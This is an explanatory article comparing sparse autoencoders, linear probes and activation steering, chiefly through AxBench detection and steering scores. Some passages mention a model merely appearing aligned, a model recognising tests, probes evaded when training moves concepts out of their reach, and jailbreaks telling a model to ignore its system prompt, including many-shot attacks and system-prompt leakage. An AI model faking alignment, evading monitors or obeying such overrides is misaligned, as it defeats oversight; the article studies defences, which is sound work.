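# Comparing sparse autoencoders, linear probes and activation steering as AI safety techniques

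## Three ways to use a model's internal activations

Linear probes, activation steering and sparse autoencoders all work with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs, which changes what the model writes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks the activations down into a large set of components, many of which match concepts that people recognise. Researchers have used SAEs for detection and steering, and to look for properties that nobody had thought to name.

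All three techniques belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says interpretability matters for safety because behavioural methods, such as safety training and adversarial testing, may not catch a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

Because the techniques overlap, researchers can compare them on the same task. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH* because no benchmark for direct comparisons existed. Most of the comparative evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so the results may not carry over.

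### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Barez and colleagues write one layer as

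$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where Attn is the attention step, which moves information between tokens, MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its part. The running total is the residual stream. Because everything enters by addition, whatever one layer (or an outside experimenter) puts into the stream stays available to the layers after it.

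Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses a toy model whose residual stream has only three. At a middle layer, the last token of a user's request has the activation $h = (2, 2, 0)$. All numbers in this example are invented.

A single entry of an activation vector usually means little on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the view that concepts instead correspond to directions in the space of activations. Under this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, a text that expresses two concepts with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ has an activation of roughly $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the concepts' directions. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, you can measure the concept by projecting the activation onto its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction.

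A related idea, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, since each active concept also looks like a faint trace of others. Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in a toy network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, because interference does little harm when concepts are rarely active together.

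How many dimensions a network needs depends on how one reads the concepts back. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), in theoretical models a single linear map that must recover every combination of concepts needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of concepts. Sparse optimisation, which looks for the few active concepts that best explain the activation, can work with a width proportional to that number. This theoretical advantage is part of the appeal of sparse methods.

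Neither hypothesis is settled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week laid out on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can treat any counterexample as a concept it doesn't cover. The superposition hypothesis has gaps too. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary-learning methods, which include SAEs, can recover interpretable components even without superposition.

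### Reading a concept: difference in means and linear probes

The simplest detector needs two piles of labelled examples, one with the concept and one without. Take the average activation of each pile and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

Suppose the toy model's activations average $(3, 1, 0)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 0, 2)$ on harmless ones. The difference in means is $(2, 1, -2)$, and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the unit direction $v = (\tfrac23, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$. The request's score is the dot product $v \cdot h = (4 + 2 - 0)/3 = 2$. The average harmful request scores about 2.3 and the average harmless one about −0.7, so this one looks harmful.

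A linear probe uses the same data but learns its direction by training. It outputs a probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ to bring $p$ near 1 on positive examples and near 0 on negative ones. (Many versions also learn a constant to add inside the brackets.) If training arrives at $w = (1, 0, -1)$, then $w \cdot h = 2$ and $p = 0.88$. For the average harmless request $w \cdot h = -1$ and $p = 0.27$.

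The two directions differ even though they come from the same examples. Harmful requests also average 1 higher on the second entry, but the probe gives that entry no weight. This can happen when an entry is noisy or duplicates information in the other entries, because training only rewards separating the piles. So a vector that detects a concept well may not match how the model writes that concept into its activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes this point about SAE encoders.

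A probe's accuracy also depends heavily on how its labels are defined. Lee and colleagues recount an earlier experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Even 99% accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations, and testing whether the model uses it to produce its output requires an intervention.

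### Writing a concept: activation steering

Steering is such an intervention. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation with

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction of the concept and $a$ is the steering strength. With the difference-in-means direction and $a = 3$, the toy activation becomes $(2,2,0) + (2,1,-2) = (4, 3, -2)$, and its score along $v$ goes from 2 to 5. With $a = -3$ it becomes $(0, 1, 2)$ and the score falls to −1, among the harmless requests. The later layers then compute from the altered vector, and the text that comes out may change.

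The steering direction can come from a difference in means, a probe's weights or an SAE. Steering along a direction computed from raw activations, without an SAE, is called dense steering. Whatever the source, the strength needs tuning, because too little has no visible effect and too much produces gibberish. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests, but as Barez and colleagues point out, this does not mean that the direction is the only place where the model represents refusal.

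### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE starts without any labels. Its training data are activations collected while a language model processes ordinary text, and its task is to rebuild each activation out of a small number of parts. It has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation itself, and each hidden unit is a feature. Feature $i$ has an encoder direction $u_i$, which detects it, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which writes it:

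$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either silent or active with some positive strength; $b_i$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, are instead trained with a penalty on the *number* of active features, and they set any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

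Give the toy model an SAE with five features and $b_{\text{dec}} = 0$. Feature 1, which fires mostly on text about weapons, has encoder direction $(1, 0.5, -1)$ and constant −1, so on $h = (2,2,0)$ its value is $2 + 1 - 0 - 1 = 2$. Feature 2, which fires on questions, has encoder direction $(0, 1.5, 1)$ and constant −1, and also comes to 2. The other three come out negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. With decoder directions $d_1 = (0.8, 0, -0.6)$ and $d_2 = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ the reconstruction is

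$$\hat h = 2d_1 + 2d_2 = (1.6, 1.6, 0)$$

which misses the true activation by $r = (0.4, 0.4, 0)$. The loss is 0.32 for the error plus $4\lambda$ for the two active features.

This SAE can be used to detect weapons talk by reading the value of $f_1$. Templeton and colleagues steer by *clamping* a feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value regardless of what the encoder computed. Clamping feature 1 to 5 gives an edited reconstruction $5d_1 + 2d_2 = (4, 1.6, -1.8)$. They then add back the reconstruction error $r$, which gives $(4.4, 2, -1.8)$. Without this step, passing the activation through the SAE would disturb the model even if no feature were edited. The disturbance would be sizeable, because their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

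Once the error is back in, the arithmetic simplifies. Clamping feature $i$ to a value $\alpha$ amounts to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping a feature is activation steering along its decoder direction $d_i$, with a strength that is greater at tokens where the feature was less active. Wu and colleagues instead add a fixed multiple of $d_i$, exactly as in dense steering.

Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so its total feature count overstates how many are useful. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its highest observed value,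 the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping features to about a hundred times their maximum typically made the model repeat a single token.

### Three jobs, and an awkward comparison

Safety researchers want these tools for monitoring, correction and auditing. In monitoring, a developer knows what to look for, such as requests for help with a weapon, and wants an alarm when it appears. In correction, the developer wants to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example to make it flatter users less. In auditing, the auditor wants to find out what is wrong with a model without starting from a list of faults, and so has to discover properties that nobody has specified.

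One investigation can combine these uses. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, describes how Anthropic built a linear probe to detect when its Mythos model recognised that it was in a test. The probe indicated that the model did so 8 to 17% of the time, and Anthropic then suppressed the concept to see what would happen. The post warns against penalising a model during training whenever a probe fires, because training may move the concept to another direction, where the probe no longer detects it.

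The techniques are hard to compare because they take different inputs and do different things. A probe needs labels for training, while an SAE can be trained without them but produces features that have no names. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Someone who wants the feature for "harmful request" has to search for it using labelled examples or rely on descriptions written by another language model. When a probe trained on labels is compared with a feature chosen by its description, the result therefore depends partly on how good the labels and descriptions are.

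A probe only reads activations and steering only writes to them, so the two can't be compared directly. An SAE does both, and may do one well and the other badly. Whether SAEs beat the baselines therefore has no single answer, because the baseline depends on the task.

An early trial by Templeton and colleagues shows how much a comparison between methods depends on its setup. They took seven concepts for which steering with an SAE feature had already worked, and built a difference-in-means vector for each from only one or two positive and negative examples. These vectors worked as well as the features on two concepts and failed to steer usefully on the other five. Both the choice of concepts and the small number of examples favored SAEs, and the researchers said that with more examples the other methods might do as well or better. They thought features were mainly valuable for finding abstractions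 that nobody had thought to specify. A probe can't do this, but it is also the hardest use to evaluate, because there are no known correct answers to check against.

### How researchers keep score

Researchers usually measure detection with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs of harmful and harmless requests are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only ranking, so developers still have to choose the score above which the detector flags a request.

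F1 depends on the alarm threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that get flagged). With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags two of the three harmful requests and nothing else, so precision is 1, recall is ⅔ and F1 is 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 reduces F1 to 0.67. F1 also changes with how common positives are, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

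Either number can overstate how well a detector works if the test examples resemble the training examples too closely. An out-of-distribution test uses different kinds of data, such as text in other languages, text on other topics, or requests disguised as fiction. This is often the most important test for a monitor, because the people who collected the training examples will not have thought of every form a harmful request can take.

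Steered outputs have no correct answers to check against, so researchers usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the output according to written instructions. Judges cost little to run and can handle long free-form text, but they make errors, and their grades change with the wording of the instructions. They also have to grade more than whether the concept appears. A model steered strongly enough towards the Golden Gate Bridge will mention it in every sentence without answering the question, so Wu and colleagues had their judge also rate whether the response was fluent and whether it addressed the user's instruction.

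## AxBench: 500 concepts to detect and to steer

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 and published it that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In its detection test, a method has to distinguish responses that contain a concept from responses that don't. In its steering test, a method has to make a model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Both tests use the same concepts, which makes the results comparable, and they show that methods that detect a concept well often can't steer with it. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well as the best method but steered worse than SAEs, which were not competitive on either test.

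### Where the concepts and examples come from

Each concept in AxBench is a short description of a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". A language model wrote each description from text on which the feature fires, and the website Neuronpedia publishes them. Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B.

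Training a probe requires labelled text, so each concept's description comes with 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. For each positive example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers an instruction and works the concept into its answer. The negatives are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. Each label applies to a whole response and doesn't mark which words express the concept. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), generating the examples cost less than a cent per concept, and AxBench also comes with a larger set of about 16,000 concepts.

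The detection test uses about 72 further examples per concept and adds hard negatives, which contain words related to the concept but used with a different meaning. For a concept about apple trees, a hard negative might discuss Apple's laptops. A detector that only looks for the word "apple" will get these wrong. Each detector scores every token, and the highest score becomes the response's score, so one clear mention is enough to give the whole response a high score.

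### Detection, and how much of it is vocabulary

Averaged over the four settings, difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940. The SAE reached 0.695 when Wu and colleagues used the feature whose description had supplied the concept, and 0.917 when they searched for the feature that best separated the labelled training examples. The SAE was the same in both cases, so most of the deficit in the lower score came from using the wrong feature.

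Someone who picks a feature by its description can expect roughly the lower figure, which means ranking about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. With 144 labelled examples, they could find a much better feature, but a probe trained on the same examples would do slightly better.

A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a response and how often each appears, scores 0.914 on AxBench's detection test. It does about as well as the best-chosen SAE feature without access to Gemma's activations. Most of the test can therefore be passed on vocabulary alone, and looking inside the model improves the score by only about 0.03 at best.

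Part of the reason is surely that many concept descriptions are about words ("terms related to..."), and a response that includes terms related to casinos will contain words such as "casino" and "roulette". The way the examples were produced may also help the classifier. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector can improve its score by recognising phrases GPT-4o-mini uses often. The hard negatives should reduce that advantage, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those as well.

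This doesn't invalidate AxBench's ranking of detectors, but the benchmark provides little evidence about how the methods compare at detecting deception or disguised requests, where a monitor can't rely on telltale words.

### Scoring a steered answer

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues took ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots. They ran each method on all ten at 14 steering strengths, with answers of at most 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and calculated the score from the other five. The split matters because the best strength varies between concepts, and choosing it on the scored answers would inflate the results of every method with a tunable strength.

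GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge. It rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears ($s_c$), whether the answer follows the instruction ($s_i$) and whether it is fluent ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_c} + \dfrac{1}{s_i} + \dfrac{1}{s_f}}$$

Suppose an answer fully expresses the concept (2), only half follows the instruction (1) and is perfectly fluent (2). Its score is $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$, below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so an answer that ignores the question scores 0, as does an otherwise excellent answer that never mentions the concept.

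Because so many answers score 0, an average score behaves rather like a success rate. Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAEs averaged 0.165. If every successful answer scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, about 60% of answers would have succeeded with prompting and about 11% with SAEs.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
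| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

The linear probe averaged 0.098, lower than every method in the table. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations at four layers. Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method with the benchmark.

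Difference in means beat the SAE in all four settings, but in two of them the margin was less than 0.03. On average, it scored 0.07 higher than the SAE, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.30 higher than difference in means, the largest gap in the ranking. The results therefore support training a direction for steering much more strongly than they support difference in means, the simplest baseline. On these models, both difference in means and SAE features failed on most answers.

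A prompt doesn't act at any particular layer, and prompting scored almost the same on both of the 9B model's concept lists, so the lists are about equally hard. The fall in ReFT-r1's score from 0.630 to 0.401 is therefore probably due to the layer at which it intervened. Steering at layer 31 leaves the model fewer layers in which to turn the change into sensible text.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

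The probe's pair of results, 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering, looks like a contradiction. A model with two-dimensional activations shows why it isn't one. Let $s$ be the strength of the concept in a piece of text, and let $n$ be something unrelated that also varies from text to text, such as how formal the writing is. Suppose the model stores them as

$$h = (s + n,\; n) = s\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1)$$

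The best direction for reading $s$ is $(1, -1)$. The dot product is $(s + n) - n = s$, so the unrelated part cancels exactly. Training will push a probe towards this direction, because subtracting the second entry removes the noise from the first.

But when the concept gets stronger by 1, the activation moves by $(1, 0)$. That is the direction in which the model itself writes the concept. Steering along the probe's direction does something else:

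$$h + a\,(1, -1) = (s + n + a,\; n - a)$$

The later layers process this as they would text with concept strength $s + 2a$ and formality $n - a$. Formality has fallen by half as much as concept strength has risen.

A text with $s = 0$ and $n = 1$ has $h = (1, 1)$. Adding $4\,(1, 0)$ gives $(5, 1)$, which raises the concept $s$ to 4 and leaves $n$ at 1. Adding $2\,(1, -1)$ gives $(3, -1)$, which also raises $s$ to 4 but lowers $n$ to $-1$. If $n$ is never negative in real text, the later layers then receive an activation unlike any in training, and the output may turn to gibberish. A probe on the steered activation would read 4 in both cases, so by that measure both would fully succeed.

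Difference in means finds $(1, 0)$ in this model, as long as $n$ has the same average in both sets of examples. It can be a worse detector than the probe because its output is $s + n$, with the noise still included. If $s$ is 0 or 1 and $n$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, its AUROC is 0.76 while the probe's is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, its AUROC is above 0.999 and the difference hardly matters. In AxBench the two methods tied on detection, so the probe's ability to cancel noise gave it no advantage, but difference in means steered more than twice as well.

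Gemma's activations have thousands of entries, which makes the probe's problem worse. With 144 examples and that many dimensions, a huge number of directions separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and the probe's training objective doesn't favor the one that the model uses.

The toy model also suggests why difference in means steers poorly in absolute terms. Its piles have to differ only in the concept, but AxBench's piles also have different authors and use different instructions. If $n$ averages 0.5 higher in the positives, the difference in means becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and steering along it also changes the unrelated property. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the low score, but it is consistent with the data.

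A direction that steers well can also be a poor detector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a light add-on, which it calls a shift adapter, on the 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B. Raising the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.03 increased the adapter's steering score from 0.851 to 0.867, which is higher than any score in the table above for the 2B model. Its AUROC as a detector fell from 0.607 to 0.571, only slightly better than chance.

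### ReFT-r1: one direction for both jobs

Wu and colleagues wanted a single direction that would do both jobs, and ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) trains one directly. It starts by reading every token of a training response with a candidate direction $w$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i)$$

It then takes the average of the $k$ largest readings and uses that as the steering strength, along the same direction:

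$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

The steered model now has to predict the response, and training adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t},\, h') \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y_t$ is the response's token number $t$.

Say a response about a casino has four tokens with readings of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and $k = 2$. The average of the top two is 2, so the method adds $2w$ to the activations. If that makes the casino response more likely, the first term of the loss goes down. The reading of 0.5 is outside the top two, so it adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss. The first term trains $w$ to change what the model writes. It also trains $w$ to respond to the concept, because if every reading were zero, the method would add nothing to the activations. The penalty pushes the readings on the remaining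 tokens toward zero. Gemma's own weights stay fixed.

ReFT-r1 is competitive with difference in means on detection, and its steering score of 0.543 is well over three times the SAE's. It seems to steer well because it is trained on the model's output, not because its steering is linked to its detection readings. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a single vector on almost the same objective but without that link. On the layer-20 concepts, that vector scored 0.504 for the 2B model and 0.633 for the 9B model, against 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Including the detector doesn't visibly weaken steering, so ReFT-r1 is still a good choice if you want both detection and steering.

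### How fair the test was to SAEs

AxBench gives SAEs one advantage by taking every concept from an SAE feature, so the SAE should have a feature that matches each concept. Concepts from another source might not have a matching feature.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the automatic descriptions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature fires on legal disclaimers but its description mentions casinos, the judge will look for casinos in the steered text and give the SAE a zero. The supervised methods don't have this problem, because they learn from examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same description the judge uses. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with a better-chosen feature, which suggests that bad matches were common.

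The test also allows the SAE only one feature per concept. An SAE may split a broad concept across several features, and any one of them will then miss cases or steer towards something too narrow. A supervised method can choose any direction in activation space, including a mixture of several features.

AxBench also steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on the base model, the version before Google trained it to follow instructions. This mismatch could have lowered the SAEs' scores, but it can't explain much of the result, because the 9B model's SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned version and averaged 0.166 on steering, against 0.164 for the 2B model's.

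The strongest objection is to how the SAE features were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports nearly tripling the SAE score by choosing features based on their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen also dispute that simple baselines win.

The trained methods' scores may also be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that ReFT-r1 and LoReFT learn to imitate and then graded the results. If it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, that would help these methods but not the SAE. Wu and colleagues' human-readable ratings scale does not rule this out, though the bias would have to be very large to account for the gap between 0.165 and 0.543.

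### Later scores on the same benchmark

Most later work on AxBench has gone into closing the gap between steering and prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed the training objective. (Four of them also worked on AxBench.) Their method, RePS, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the vector is added, the response with the concept should become the more likely one. When the vector's direction is removed from the activations, the plain response should. The removal step is

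$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

which subtracts whatever amount of the concept the activation contains and leaves it alone if there is none.

On the 9B model's layer-20 concepts, a single vector trained this way scored 0.892, far above ReFT-r1's 0.630. In the same study, a vector trained on the ordinary objective, which only makes the concept response likely, scored 0.788. It was trained with the same amount of tuning and with steering strengths that varied at random. So about 60% of the improvement over ReFT-r1 came without the new objective's paired responses.

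*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce the intervention from a written steering instruction, so a new concept doesn't need its own trained vector. The network trains on up to about 16,000 instructions from AxBench. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, it beat every supervised steering method that had trained on those concepts, but did slightly worse than prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte asked what a prompt does to the activations in the first place. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), therefore learns how strongly to steer at each token:

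$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

This step reads the activation along $w$ and writes to it along $v$, which can be a different direction. An SAE feature also has separate encoder and decoder directions, but here $w$ and $v$ are both learned from labelled examples. The strongest version applies such a step at every layer and trains all the steps to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes.

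The table shows the scores on the layer-20 concepts, as Heyman and Vandeputte collected them.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Single vector, trained to match prompted activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
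| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The first five methods all add one fixed vector at one layer when the model runs, yet their scores on the 9B model range from 0.191 to 0.903. The weak 2025 results for difference in means and SAEs therefore reflect poor choices of vector rather than a weakness in steering by adding a vector. The ranking also differs between the two models. Matching the prompted activations gave the best single vector on the larger model but a worse one than ReFT-r1 on the smaller.

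Heyman and Vandeputte found that PSR beat prompting on the 2B model because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A higher concept rating can still raise the harmonic mean when relevance falls, as long as no rating gets too close to zero.

Tuning can change these scores as much as a new method can. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights, originally scored 0.641 on the 2B model's layer-20 concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* trained its own LoRA on AxBench concepts for the same model and reached 0.914, choosing the learning rate for each concept using the other 499. Some papers also choose the steering strength using the test instructions, so comparing scores across papers requires care.

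*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the quality of the answers behind these averages by counting only concepts whose answers met a minimum rating for fluency and for following the instruction. With the minimum at 1 out of 2, all 50 of its concepts passed for every method. Above 1.2, the number of concepts that failed rose sharply, especially for the methods that steered most strongly. Above 1.6, no concept passed for every method. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that scores vary more with steering vectors than with prompting, so a developer who relies on a vector can be less sure of the result each time.

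The 128-token limit probably makes prompting look worse than it is. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested prompted models at several lengths and found that scores rose with length for almost all of them, with the best average at 768 tokens. They then tested two larger models on 100 concepts at 768 tokens. Prompting scored 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B, while the RePS vector scored 1.230 and 1.269. Prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, so its lead may well be wider on frontier models. AxBench's concepts and instructions are all in English, and *CLaS-Bench* (2026) points out that the benchmark leaves open how well steering works in other languages.

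### Steering when the user resists

If prompting works better than most steering methods, a developer needs another reason to modify activations. Wu, Yu and colleagues looked for one by testing suppression, where the aim is to keep a concept out of the answer. They reversed the concept rating to $2 - s_c$ and applied their vectors with negative strength. When users simply asked for text about the concept, a system prompt telling the model to avoid it still worked best, scoring 1.258 on the 27B model against 1.031 for the RePS vector.

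The ranking changed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test used 20 concepts that a program can check, such as whether a response includes a telephone number, so the concept rating no longer depended on an LLM judge. On the 12B model, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.427, one placed after it scored 0.171, and the RePS vector scored 0.870. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.275, 0.135 and 0.734. Prompts were a weaker defense on the larger model, which the researchers attributed to its being better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

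The vector's advantage was smaller against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rules. On the 12B model, the vector clearly beat a system prompt placed before the user's message but only matched one placed after it. However, when the system prompt came after the message, the model sometimes revealed its contents in the answer.

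## Whether better feature selection rescues sparse autoencoders

AxBench identified each SAE feature by a description of the text that activates it. Two later papers argue that SAEs steered so badly because this method selected poor features, and that the same SAEs contain better ones. They are partly right, since well-chosen features steer much better than AxBench's average. But neither paper starts from a concept that a user wants and compares the best feature for it with a vector trained on the same examples, so neither shows that SAEs are the better choice for that user. The best evidence for SAEs comes from a third paper, which steers with many features at once.

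Choosing features by what they detect seems to be a poor way to find ones that steer well. Wu and colleagues also steered with the feature that best separated their labelled examples. That feature detected concepts far better than the one chosen by description but steered about as badly, scoring 0.186 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.143 at layer 31. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) ran a different kind of test, steering with the ten features per task whose scores were most strongly associated with the model's answers. This changed the probability of the answer by a median of only 0.02 to 0.09%.

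### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing two roles. An input feature tracks something in the text the model has read, while an output feature makes the model write particular words. They tell the two apart with the logit lens, which takes the feature's decoder direction and applies the model's final step, the one that turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature should promote.

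The input score measures whether the feature also fires on those tokens. It is calculated by taking up to 100 sentences that activate the feature, finding the token in each where the feature is strongest, and computing the share of these tokens that are on the list.

The output score measures an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified, and the score looks at whichever listed token has become the most likely to come next:

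$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If steering raises the probability of "hair" from almost zero to 0.8, making it the most likely next token, the score is about 0.8. The rank hardly matters, because in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens even a rank of 1,000 only multiplies the probability by 0.996. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU and needs no examples of the concept.

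One layer-8 feature whose list consists of forms of "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

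Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the number of listed tokens in a short steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This is weak evidence, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes the tokens on that list. AxBench is a more independent test, since its judge checks the steered text for the concept given in the feature's description.

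### The output-score filter on AxBench

The table shows the steering scores on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, with stricter filters further down.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
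| *AxBench's published SAE score* | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement on AxBench, but their features scored higher than AxBench's even without the filter. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31, where about three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came before any filtering.

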